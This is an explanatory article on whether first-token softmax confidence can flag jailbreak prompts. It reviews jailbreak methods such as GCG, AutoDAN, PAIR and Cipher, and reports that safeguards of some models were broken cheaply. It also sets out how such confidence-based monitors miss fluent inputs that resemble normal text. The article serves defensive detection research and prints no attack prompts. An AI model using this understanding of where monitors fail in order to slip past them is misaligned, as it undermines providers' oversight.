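# Can maximum softmax probability, a detector of unfamiliar inputs, also detect jailbreak prompts?

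## The question and the terms it needs

A jailbreak prompt is a prompt crafted to make a safety-trained language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Companies that sell access to language models want to catch such prompts before an answer goes out, but screening adds to their computing costs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of separate screening classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs for the company's Claude models, while the next generation, which reuses computations the model performs anyway, adds about 1%. Safeguards also vary widely between developers. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while the other two models withstood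 the tests.

Before a language model writes the first word of its answer, it computes a probability for each word it could begin with. If jailbreak prompts tend to lower the largest of these probabilities, a provider could flag prompts for which it falls below a cut-off, without running a second model or processing the text again. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector based on this idea, called Free Jailbreak Detection.

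Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed maximum softmax probability in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* as a score for classifiers, systems that sort an input into one of a fixed set of labels. They wanted to detect inputs the classifier gets wrong and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. They treated inputs deliberately built to fool a model as a separate problem and left it to another paper. So it is far from obvious that the score should also detect jailbreaks, especially those that read like ordinary text.

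### From logits to first-token confidence

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. To choose the next token, a model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score and can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

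The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is simply the largest of the pᵢ.

Chen and colleagues give a toy case with three possible outputs. Logits of 10, 9 and 1 become probabilities of 0.731, 0.269 and 0.0001, for an MSP of 0.731. Logits of 10, 8 and 8 become 0.787, 0.106 and 0.106, for an MSP of 0.787. The top logit is 10 both times, so the difference in MSP comes entirely from the other two. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits (adding 5 to all of them changes nothing), and its response is steep. With only two outputs, a lead of three points gives the top one a probability of 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed the high confidence that classifiers often attach to wrong answers to this steepness. They therefore used MSP to rank inputs against one another, not as the literal probability of being right. Dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature before softmax shrinks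 or stretches the gaps.

For a classifier of handwritten digits, n is ten, while for a language model it is the size of the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of tokens or more. First-token confidence is the MSP of the distribution from which the model picks the first token of its reply. Chen and colleagues flag a prompt when its first-token confidence falls below a threshold T. The model has by then processed the whole prompt but written nothing, so a flag can stop the reply before the user sees any of it. Anyone who runs the model can read the first-token confidence directly, and an outsider can get it where a commercial interface returns token probabilities, as ChatGPT's did for Chen and colleagues' experiments.

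### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

The true positive rate is the share of jailbreaks that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags. A benign prompt contains no harmful request and no attempt to get around safety training. If the detector flags every prompt that scores below a threshold T, raising T can increase both rates but cannot lower either, so a provider may have to flag more benign prompts to catch more jailbreaks.

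In practice, the false positive rate decides whether a detector is usable, because benign prompts vastly outnumber jailbreaks. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, including 1,000 jailbreaks, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 900 jailbreaks and flags 9,990 harmless prompts, or about eleven false alarms for every jailbreak it catches. Anthropic reports that its newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of live traffic. At that rate, the same million prompts would produce about 500 false alarms.

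Recognising a jailbreak prompt is different from establishing that the prompt drew out a forbidden answer. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks from a model's internal layers, makes this distinction and attempts only to recognise the prompt. First-token confidence can likewise be used only to recognise the prompt, because many jailbreak prompts fail and the outcome is not yet known at the first token.

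Researchers usually compare detectors across all thresholds. They plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and report the area under it, the AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the AUROC can also be read as a probability. For jailbreaks, it is the chance that a random jailbreak gets a more suspicious score than a random benign prompt. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

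Values far below 0.5 are easy to misread as total failure. Take nine invented prompts, with low confidence counting as suspicious:

| Prompts | First-token confidence |
| --- | --- |
| Five jailbreaks | 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.80 |
| Four benign prompts | 0.85, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 |

There are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to pair a jailbreak with a benign prompt. The jailbreak has the lower confidence in only one, 0.80 against 0.85, so the AUROC is 1/20, or 0.05. A score unrelated to jailbreaking would rank about ten of the pairs correctly. Ranking nineteen incorrectly would be very unlikely unless confidence and jailbreaking were closely related. With T at 0.88, the rule "flag anything below T" catches one of the five jailbreaks and flags every benign prompt. If the rule is reversed to "flag anything above T", it catches four of the five jailbreaks with no false alarms, and the AUROC becomes 0.95.

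To use the rule, somebody has to know whether to flag high or low scores. Working that out requires labelled prompts as well as the scores, and the labelled jailbreaks have to resemble the ones that will arrive later.

A high AUROC does not show that a detector raises few false alarms either, because AUROC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates, including many that no provider would tolerate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, consider ordinary AUROC unreliable for this reason. They instead measure the area on a logarithmic scale, for false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

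### What jailbreak prompts look like

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. The definition does not limit what P′ looks like, and the modified prompts researchers use for testing vary widely.

GCG and MAC, two automated jailbreak methods, leave the request readable but attach a short string of word fragments and symbols that no person would write. AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and PAIR generate fluent prose. The hand-written jailbreaks that circulate online are also fluent, and many of them set up a role for the model to play. Cipher combines plain instructions with encoded text.

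Gibberish jailbreaks are the easier target because a cruder tool, perplexity, already exists for them. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It is computed from the average log-probability of the text's tokens, and a nonsense suffix tends to raise it. But computing it for every prompt usually requires an extra pass through a model, and it gives little signal when the jailbreak is fluent English. A score that needed no extra pass and also worked on fluent jailbreaks would be much more useful than another gibberish filter.

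Wei and colleagues also proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. Competing objectives arise when a prompt makes a model's training to be fluent and follow instructions conflict with its training to be safe. Mismatched generalization arises when a prompt lies outside the safety training data but within the much broader pretraining data, so the model can respond to it but has never learned to refuse it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this explanation a prominent hypothesis and considers the reasons for particular failures insufficiently understood.

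Chen and colleagues sort their test attacks by these two causes, and the result does not line up with how the text looks:

| Attack | Text of the prompt | Cause, as Chen and colleagues sort it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG, MAC | Request plus unreadable string | Competing objectives |
| AutoDAN, AdvPrompter | Fluent | Competing objectives |
| PAIR | Fluent | Mismatched generalization |
| Hand-written | Fluent | Some of each |
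| Cipher | Partly in code | Mismatched generalization |

Some of these assignments are debatable. For example, PAIR's prompts are ordinary sentences, and it is not clear that they lie further from the safety training data than AutoDAN's do. The table is still a useful reminder that jailbreak prompts can differ in kind and in their effect on the model.

### The argument for transfer

The case for using MSP on jailbreaks needs four premises:

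1. MSP is low on unfamiliar inputs.
2. Jailbreak prompts are unfamiliar, or they lower confidence for some other reason.
3. First-token confidence plays the part in a language model that class confidence plays in a classifier.
4. One direction (low means suspicious) and one threshold work across models and kinds of attack.

The sections that follow test these in turn. They are largely independent, so evidence for one does little to support the others.

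The "or" in premise 2 separates two explanations for the drop in confidence, and Chen and colleagues suggest both. On the unfamiliarity explanation, jailbreaks are OOD inputs for the language model while benign prompts match its training data, and confidence drops for much the same reason as in Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifiers. On the conflict explanation, a safety-trained model still gives refusal substantial probability when a jailbreak pushes it to comply. The probability is then split between two kinds of opening, so no single token gets a large share. If the conflict explanation is right, the argument can't rely on premise 1. The detector might still work, but a decade of results on unfamiliar images would be no reason to expect it to. The unfamiliarity explanation is weakest for fluent jailbreaks, because a model trained on a large part of the internet has been trained on a great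 deal of fiction, role play and polite requests.

Premise 3 rests on an analogy between labels and tokens. A classifier's labels normally exclude one another, since a handwritten digit is either a 3 or an 8, but different first tokens can often begin the same answer. A model may be about equally likely to open a recipe with "Sure" or "Here" and then give the same recipe. Its first-token confidence is then near one half, even though the recipe itself is not in doubt. Earlier work also read confidence from token logits for a different purpose, according to *SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes another logit-based detector. That purpose was to judge the quality of a response, for instance to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, rather than to defend against jailbreaks.

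As for premise 4, the general definition of a detector in Chen and colleagues' paper allows jailbreaks to fall on either side of the threshold, but their rule flags only one side. Suppose that one attack lowers confidence and gives an AUROC of 0.95, while another raises it and gives 0.05 against the same benign prompts. If the two attacks are mixed in equal numbers, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, the same as for a score that contains no information. A researcher who knows which attack produced each prompt could reverse the rule for one of them, but a provider could not, because it has to set the rule before the prompt arrives.

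## What maximum softmax probability detects

The evidence for Premise 1, that MSP is low on unfamiliar inputs, comes from classifiers. Hendrycks and Gimpel used MSP for two tasks. In error detection, all the inputs come from the same source as the training data, and the task is to tell whether the classifier labeled an input correctly. In OOD detection, the task is to tell whether an input comes from the training distribution.

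Error detection and OOD detection overlap, but they can also conflict. A digit classifier that reads a smudged handwritten 7 as a 1 has made an error on an in-distribution input. A photograph of a cat is OOD, and any digit the classifier assigns to it is wrong. But a 7 printed in an unusual typeface is also OOD for a classifier trained on handwriting, and the classifier may well read it correctly. If it does, an error detector should let the printed 7 through, even though an OOD detector should flag it.

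### The original experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained ordinary classifiers and recorded the largest softmax probability for each test input. Using this probability to detect misclassified inputs gave an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.93 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 0.87 on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes). The AUROC was 0.82 for a simple classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative.

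For OOD detection, they paired each training set with data from somewhere else. These are some of the results:

| Training data | Other data | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SUN, photographs of scenes | 0.95 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | Omniglot, handwritten characters | 0.96 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | Random noise (Gaussian) | 0.90 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | notMNIST, characters in typefaces | 0.85 |
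| Posts on 15 newsgroup subjects | Posts on 5 other newsgroup subjects | 0.75 |
| Newswire | Tweets | 0.80 |
| Newswire | Weblogs | 0.61 |

MSP tends to detect unfamiliar inputs less well when they are closer to the training data. The newswire rows show this best because both use the same classifier, which labels each word of a *Wall Street Journal* text as a noun, a verb and so on. MSP separates tweets from newspaper prose better than it separates weblogs, which are more like newspaper prose. For weblogs, the AUROC was 0.61, not far above guessing. Hendrycks and Gimpel marked the weblogs as unusually close to the training data, and the classifier's average confidence on them was 93%, compared with 81% on tweets.

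However, how strange an input looks to a person only roughly predicts how much it will lower a classifier's confidence. MSP detected random noise less well than Omniglot's handwritten characters, even though noise looks less like a digit. With the CIFAR-100 classifier, MSP also did worse on noise (0.88) than on photographs of scenes (0.91).

Hendrycks and Gimpel's speech experiments suggest that MSP detects noisy inputs better when the noise causes more errors. They added background noise, such as restaurant or train sounds, to recordings from a standard speech collection and tested two networks that identify the individual sounds of speech. The noise more than doubled the first network's transcription errors, and MSP separated noisy from clean recordings with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every type of noise. The second network, which had a different design, had an error rate of 30.4% on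 the distorted recordings, against 29.7% on the ordinary test set. For this network, MSP's AUROC fell to 0.68 for restaurant noise and 0.70 for car noise.

The second network's internal activity did contain the missing information. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained an extra module on that activity, using recordings they had distorted with artificial noise. On the same test recordings, which also included Chinese speech, the module averaged 0.97 and MSP averaged 0.80. They concluded that MSP did badly because the noise had hardly affected the network's accuracy. This is fairly direct evidence that MSP depends on whether an input confuses the model, and even a plainly unusual input may not confuse it.

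The first speech network also needed an adjustment that matters for language models. It produces a sequence, and most of the time it predicts a "blank" symbol with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel left the blank's logit out when they computed MSP, because including it blurred the difference between normal and abnormal recordings. Using MSP on any model that writes sequences requires deciding which outputs count and at which step. *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes an OOD detector for text and audio, treats MSP as a method for classifiers and considers it unsuitable for summarisation and translation.

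### How noise can get 91% confidence

The digit classifier's average confidence on random noise was 91%. None of its ten outputs means "not a digit", so one of the digits always gets the highest probability, and softmax can turn a moderate lead in the logits into high confidence. If the top logit leads each of the other nine by 9 points, the MSP is 0.999, and halving that lead to 4.5 points only lowers the MSP to 0.91.

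Ranking can still work because it depends only on the order of the scores. If most real digits get 0.99 or more, noise at 0.91 ranks below them, so the AUROC can reach 0.90. Wang and Xiao (2026) prove in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* that when a score changes, the AUROC changes by the share of pairs put into the right order minus the share put into the wrong order. Inflating every confidence therefore does not change the AUROC as long as every pair stays in the same order.

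Absolute confidence values are a poor guide for setting a threshold. The digit classifier was less confident on the digits it misclassified (86% on average) than on noise. A threshold from one model may also be useless for another. The CIFAR-100 classifier's average confidence on photographs of scenes was only 56%, but its AUROC for detecting them was 0.91, almost the same as the digit classifier's for noise.

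### The objection that MSP answers a different question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores or bigger models will not fix these failures. A classifier's confidence reflects how uncertain it is about which label to assign (label uncertainty), while OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input comes from a different distribution (OOD uncertainty). The paper argues that MSP and similar scores confuse the two. If this is right, such scores should flag familiar inputs that are ambiguous and miss strange inputs that the model classifies confidently.

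Li and colleagues tested the first prediction on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each photograph has one official label, but many show several things, and earlier researchers had asked people to list all the labels that apply. Li and colleagues ran the photographs with more than one valid label through five models. The models were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet photographs, although both came from the distribution the models were trained on. The AUROC for distinguishing the ambiguous photographs from photographs of classes outside the thousand was only around 0.6.

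To show the opposite failure, Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence it had for real trucks, so no score based on uncertainty could have separated those dogs from the trucks. The network had learned only the features that distinguish cars from trucks, and some of those features happened to fit dogs. Larger models can fail in a similar way. Networks trained on ImageNet were about as confident on pictures of striped textures as on ImageNet itself, and every uncertainty score that Li and colleagues tried performed close to chance.

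Maximum softmax probability (MSP) often misses unfamiliar images. In tests of 14 image models on three out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets, it missed 66.5% of the OOD images on average when the threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the familiar images.

Their test on text is closer to the case of jailbreaks. They used BART, a language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right 96.3% of the time on familiar material. With the threshold again set to flag 5% of familiar inputs, MSP missed 95.6% of sentence pairs taken from image captions. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would miss 95%. MSP did somewhat better on pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, missing 82.6%. The same three answers apply to the caption pairs, and the model may have been right about many of them, which would make those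 misses less serious. But the caption result shows that text can come from a clearly different source without lowering a model's confidence.

According to Li and colleagues, measuring how far an input lies from the training data in the model's internal features has the same problem. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tried to detect dogs by this distance, with an AUROC of 0.537. The network's training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two were nearly the same.

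### What defenders can reply

MSP can still be defended as a detector of wrong predictions. People who deploy a classifier mostly want to know whether its answer is right, and label uncertainty is relevant to that. Ambiguous photographs deserve a flag because the model is more likely to get them wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* similarly argues that a monitor should be judged by the wrong predictions it discards, and that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety.

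The best evidence for this reply comes from *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), which introduced the photographs of new classes that Li and colleagues later used. Yang and colleagues removed images that could pass for one of the thousand familiar classes and kept the style of photograph the same, so that a detector could not succeed by noticing a change of style. They then compared MSP with eight other scores on 13 networks. At flagging new classes, MSP had an average AUROC of 0.798, and the best of the other scores had 0.807. At flagging every image the network would get wrong, including misread images from familiar classes, MSP came first with 0.869. Max-logit, which uses the largest logit instead of its probability, got 0.841.

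Max-logit had been slightly better than MSP at flagging new classes, but it did worse on the second task. Yang and colleagues found that the two scores ranked the new classes almost identically. Max-logit gained its small lead by giving higher scores to familiar images that the network had misclassified. That helps when every familiar image counts as normal, but an error detector should give misclassified images lower scores. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still describes MSP as a strong baseline for catching misclassifications, one that elaborate alternatives rarely beat.

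Other defences of MSP are weaker. Some poor results do come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one widely used test had included a class from the training data in its OOD set, and that correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. But the paper calls its finding complementary to the argument of Li and colleagues, who used clean benchmarks. Larger models with broader training also help, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. On the photographs from outside the thousand classes, MSP missed 77.4% with a standard mid-sized network and still missed 56.2% with the largest model they tested, which was trained on internet-scale image data.

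### Where MSP stands in 2026

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to MSP. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the benchmark that many of them use, reports results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K. Some methods use the same logits as MSP but score them differently. ODIN adds a temperature, and the energy score combines all the logits into one number. Energy and max-logit both keep the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. Other methods measure distance in the network's internal features. KNN uses the distance to the nearest training examples, and Mahalanobis distance accounts for how the training data spread around each class's centre. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the part of that distance common to all classes.

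The benchmark divides OOD images into near sets, whose classes resemble those in ImageNet, and far sets, which include textures and photographs of wildlife. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, give results for three standard networks. Each cell shows the AUROC on near sets, then on far sets:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 0.74 / 0.86 | 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
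| Max-logit | 0.68 / 0.84 | 0.76 / 0.90 | 0.76 / 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.62 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.73 / 0.81 |
| KNN | 0.74 / 0.91 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.71 / 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.79 / 0.93 | 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.92 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.80 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.92 |

MSP does clearly worse than the best distance scores on far data. The gap is smaller on near data, where only relative Mahalanobis distance beats MSP on all three networks. MSP's performance also varies unusually little across networks. Energy and max-logit do better than MSP on far data with ResNet-50 but worse with the other two networks, and plain Mahalanobis distance drops from 0.79 to 0.55 on near data when the network changes.

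Shin and Kim attribute the difficulty of detecting near inputs to the fact that they activate the features typical of their assigned class much as genuine members of that class do. A far input mostly fails to activate those features, so the network's confidence and the input's position among the training data are both unusual. Their method adds a signal for deviations within the assigned class. It modestly improved near detection for all 18 detectors they tried, on all seven networks. On ViT-B/16, MSP's score rose from 0.74 to 0.78 and the score for relative Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.80 to 0.81.

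Training can change how detection methods rank against each other. *MARVEL* (2026), a training method for medical images, gets its best results with MSP, which reached AUROCs of 0.91, 0.85 and 0.92 on three datasets, while KNN reached between 0.70 and 0.72. These figures come from a specially trained system, so they are weak evidence of how well MSP works on an ordinary classifier.

Another approach, from Li, Sha and colleagues' *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), is to reject OOD inputs with one score and likely errors with another, such as MSP, each with its own threshold. Using two scores was more reliable than using one when the OOD data were far from the training data, but the second score added little when they were near it.

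### What is left of premise 1

Premise 1 is true as a tendency but wrong about the cause. MSP is low when a model spreads probability across several outputs. Unfamiliar inputs often cause this, especially when they are very different from the training data, but ambiguous familiar inputs also cause it, and some unfamiliar inputs do not.

The defence of MSP as an error detector does not easily extend to jailbreaks. A language model that complies with a jailbreak has not picked a wrong label as a classifier might, and it may give its first token as high a probability as it would when answering a harmless request. First-token confidence can flag the prompt only if the jailbreak makes the model uncertain how to begin. The conflict explanation predicts this uncertainty, but the results on classifiers give no reason to expect it.

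Those results give a rough idea of how well MSP could detect jailbreaks from their unfamiliarity alone. Fluent jailbreaks consist of ordinary sentences, so they resemble near data more than far data. MSP's AUROC was 0.61 for weblogs, 0.75 for the unseen newsgroup subjects and 0.74 to 0.77 for near images. Language models differ from these classifiers in many ways, so their range could easily be different. Still, if first-token confidence detects fluent jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.9 or more, unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the only reason.

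## What temperature does to a confidence score

Plain MSP is a mediocre detector of inputs that resemble the training data. The cheapest way to alter it is to change the temperature, and Chen and colleagues do this in their jailbreak detector. Dividing the logits by a temperature τ (tau) turns the softmax formula into

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / [exp(z₁/τ) + exp(z₂/τ) + … + exp(zₙ/τ)]

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while higher temperatures flatten the distribution and lower ones sharpen it. A detector can rescale its own copy of the logits without changing the reply, so its temperature is separate from the setting that controls how varied a chatbot's text is.

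Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the probabilities alone are enough to change the temperature. Raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to one is equivalent to dividing the logits by τ. This requires the probability of every token, so someone who sees only the few most likely tokens can't do it exactly.

Researchers have adjusted a classifier's temperature to calibrate it, so that its confidence matches its accuracy. They have also adjusted temperature in OOD detection to change how inputs rank by confidence.

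### Calibration

If a well-calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the large networks of the time were usually overconfident. Guo and colleagues corrected this by choosing the temperature that made the correct labels most probable overall on labelled examples the network had not trained on. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a finished model.

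A well-calibrated confidence score can still be a poor detector. A classifier that is 70% confident about every input and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish one input from another. Guo and colleagues also assume that the labelled examples used to fit the temperature come from the same distribution as the inputs the classifier will meet later, and an OOD detector can't assume this. Fitting can fail even on familiar data. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the classifier gets every labelled example right, the best temperature approaches zero, which pushes its confidence toward 100% on every input.

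### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used temperature for OOD detection. Their method, ODIN, has two steps:

1. Divide the logits by a temperature, usually 1,000.
2. Change every pixel of the image very slightly, in the direction that raises the top probability, and use the new top probability as the score.

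The pixel changes help because they tend to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each method missed when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. DenseNet and Wide ResNet are two network designs.

| Network and familiar images | Unfamiliar images | MSP | ODIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Cropped photographs from TinyImageNet | 34.7% | 4.3% |
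| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Cropped photographs from TinyImageNet | 38.9% | 23.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Cropped photographs of scenes | 39.3% | 8.7% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Cropped photographs of scenes | 35.0% | 21.8% |
| DenseNet, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

The drop from 34.7% to 4.3% was the headline result, but the rows for scenes are more useful for judging temperature. The best size for the pixel changes there was zero, so temperature alone produced the gains, which were large for DenseNet. This matters for jailbreaks because the pixel step has no direct equivalent for text, as Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) note in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*. They applied MSP with raised temperatures to requests typed to a digital assistant and left out the pixel step.

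ODIN hardly improved on MSP in the last row of the table, where the unfamiliar inputs are near data: the 20 held-back classes. Liang and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 on this task with three networks, and 1 was best for all three. Raising the temperature didn't help detect the images that most resembled the training data, and fluent jailbreaks are probably closer to that case than to cropped photographs of scenes.

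### Why the order can change

Temperature never changes the top token for a single prompt, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. Mattei and Loureiro also show that the top probability for a single input can only fall as the temperature rises. But it falls at different speeds for different inputs, so one input can overtake another. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the two sets of three logits from their toy case:

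| Temperature | Top probability, logits 10, 9, 1 | Top probability, logits 10, 8, 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.965 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.787 |
| 1.45 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.576 |
| 100 | 0.344 | 0.338 |

At temperature 1, the model is more confident on the input with logits 10, 8 and 8 than on the input with logits 10, 9 and 1, because the second-highest logit is two points below the top instead of one. Raising the temperature to 2 reduces the effect of these gaps, so both 8s take a substantial share of the probability, while the logit of 1 still gets very little. The model is then more confident on the second input. The order switches at a temperature of about 1.45.

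Changing the temperature can reverse the ranking of two inputs only if the model has at least three outputs. With two outputs, the top probability at a given temperature depends only on the gap between their logits, so the input with the larger gap ranks higher at every temperature. Temperature can change a detector's AUROC only through such reversals.

Chen and colleagues also give a real pair of prompts, run on Llama 2 7B. At temperature 1, the jailbreak had the higher first-token confidence, 0.9999807 against 0.9999777 for the benign prompt. At 1.25, the benign prompt had the higher confidence, 0.9998197 against 0.9998046. These figures are not quite consistent, since a top probability of 0.9999777 at temperature 1 can be at most 0.99981 at 1.25. The order could still reverse with that correction, but one pair can't show how often reversals happen or whether they usually help.

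### Low and high temperatures

The two ends of the temperature range explain what the score measures in between. Let gᵢ be the distance by which logit i falls short of the top logit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the top term gives

MSP = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−gᵢ/τ)]

where the sum runs over all outputs except the top one.

As the temperature τ approaches zero, every term in the sum shrinks, but the term with the smallest gap shrinks most slowly and soon makes up almost all of the sum. With gaps of 1 and 9 and a temperature of 0.1, the terms are exp(−10), or about 0.00005, and exp(−90), which is practically zero. The MSP is then about 1 − exp(−g/τ), where g is the gap between the top two logits, so the score ranks inputs by that gap.

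**High temperature.** When τ is much larger than all the gaps, exp(−gᵢ/τ) is close to 1 − gᵢ/τ. The denominator becomes n minus the sum of the gaps divided by τ, where n is the number of outputs. The sum of the gaps is n times the top logit's height above the mean logit, so

MSP ≈ (1/n) × [1 + (top logit − mean logit)/τ]

Since n and τ are the same for every input, the score ranks inputs by how far the top logit stands above the mean.

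The two rankings disagree in the toy case. The logits 10, 8 and 8 have the larger gap between the top two (2 against 1), while the logits 10, 9 and 1 have the larger distance from top to mean (3.33 against 1.33). At temperature 100, the formula gives 0.338 for the first set and 0.344 for the second, which match the exact values in the table.

Liang and colleagues use the same contrast to explain ODIN's success. Their network gave a photograph of a dog a high logit for "dog", a nearly equal one for "cat" and a much lower one for "truck". An unfamiliar image also had one high logit, but its other logits were close together. The dog's resemblance to a cat, although typical of familiar dogs, lowers the network's confidence at temperature 1 but has little effect at a high temperature. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a large temperature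 as turning the softmax score back into a logit score, and notes that calibration uses much lower temperatures. Liang and colleagues found that raising the temperature beyond about 100 made little further difference.

This partly answers the objection that MSP measures uncertainty about the label, because a close runner-up no longer dominates the score. For jailbreaks, however, a close runner-up may be the signal to look for, since it lowers confidence under the conflict explanation. A low temperature preserves that information, which a high one mostly discards. ODIN's rationale for raising the temperature therefore fits the unfamiliarity explanation, but it would be a reason not to if the conflict explanation is right. A low-temperature score could also flag benign prompts, since they too can have two openings with similar probabilities.

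### Why vocabulary size matters

ODIN's classifiers had at most 100 outputs, while a language model has tens of thousands. Suppose that the top token leads all the others by 15 points and that the others are equal. The top probability then depends heavily on how many others there are:

| Temperature | 9 other outputs | 32,000 other outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.999997 | 0.99 |
| 1.25 | 0.9999 | 0.84 |
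| 1.5 | 0.9996 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.05 |

At temperature 2, each of the other tokens has only 0.06% of the top token's probability, but all 32,000 together have almost 18 times its probability. A temperature that barely affects a digit classifier can therefore completely change a language model's score.

Real logits are not equal. A few plausible openings usually have much higher logits than the rest of the vocabulary, so confidence may fall more or less quickly than in the table. The calculation still shows how temperature changes which tokens affect the score. Near temperature 1, a confident model's score depends mainly on a handful of plausible openings. As the temperature rises, it depends increasingly on the rest of the vocabulary, including word fragments and pieces of other languages that could never begin a sensible reply. In the high-temperature limit, the score depends on the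 difference between the top token's logit and the average logit across the vocabulary. It is hard to see why that average would help much in detecting jailbreaks.

Temperatures also don't carry over easily between models with different vocabulary sizes. With 128,000 other tokens instead of 32,000, the top probability at temperature 1.25 would be 0.56 instead of 0.84. A provider that kept both the temperature and the threshold when it switched models could flag far more prompts, even if the top token's lead had not changed.

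### Choosing the temperature

Calibration needs only ordinary labelled data, but Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature using examples of what it was supposed to detect. For each set of unfamiliar images, they held out 1,000, tried ten temperatures and 21 sizes of pixel change, and kept the combination that missed the fewest unfamiliar images. They then tested it on the rest of the set. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this produces a separate size of pixel change for every set, and proposes a way to choose the size without any unfamiliar images.

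MSP was attractive because it needed no examples of the anomaly and so might catch kinds that nobody had seen before. Tuning like this gives up much of that advantage. A detector tuned on known jailbreaks may do well on more of the same kinds, but that is not evidence that it will catch a new kind. Gangal and colleagues make the general point about text that a limited set of examples is unlikely to cover unsuitable requests, which are an open class that includes slang, rhetorical questions and mixed languages.

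The usual reply is that tuning one or two numbers leaves little room for overfitting. Liang and colleagues checked this by tuning ODIN on one set of images and testing it on others. With settings tuned on random noise, ODIN missed 4.3% of the cropped TinyImageNet photographs, the same as with settings tuned on those photographs. In one of the worst cases, the miss rate rose from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far below plain MSP's 40.7%.

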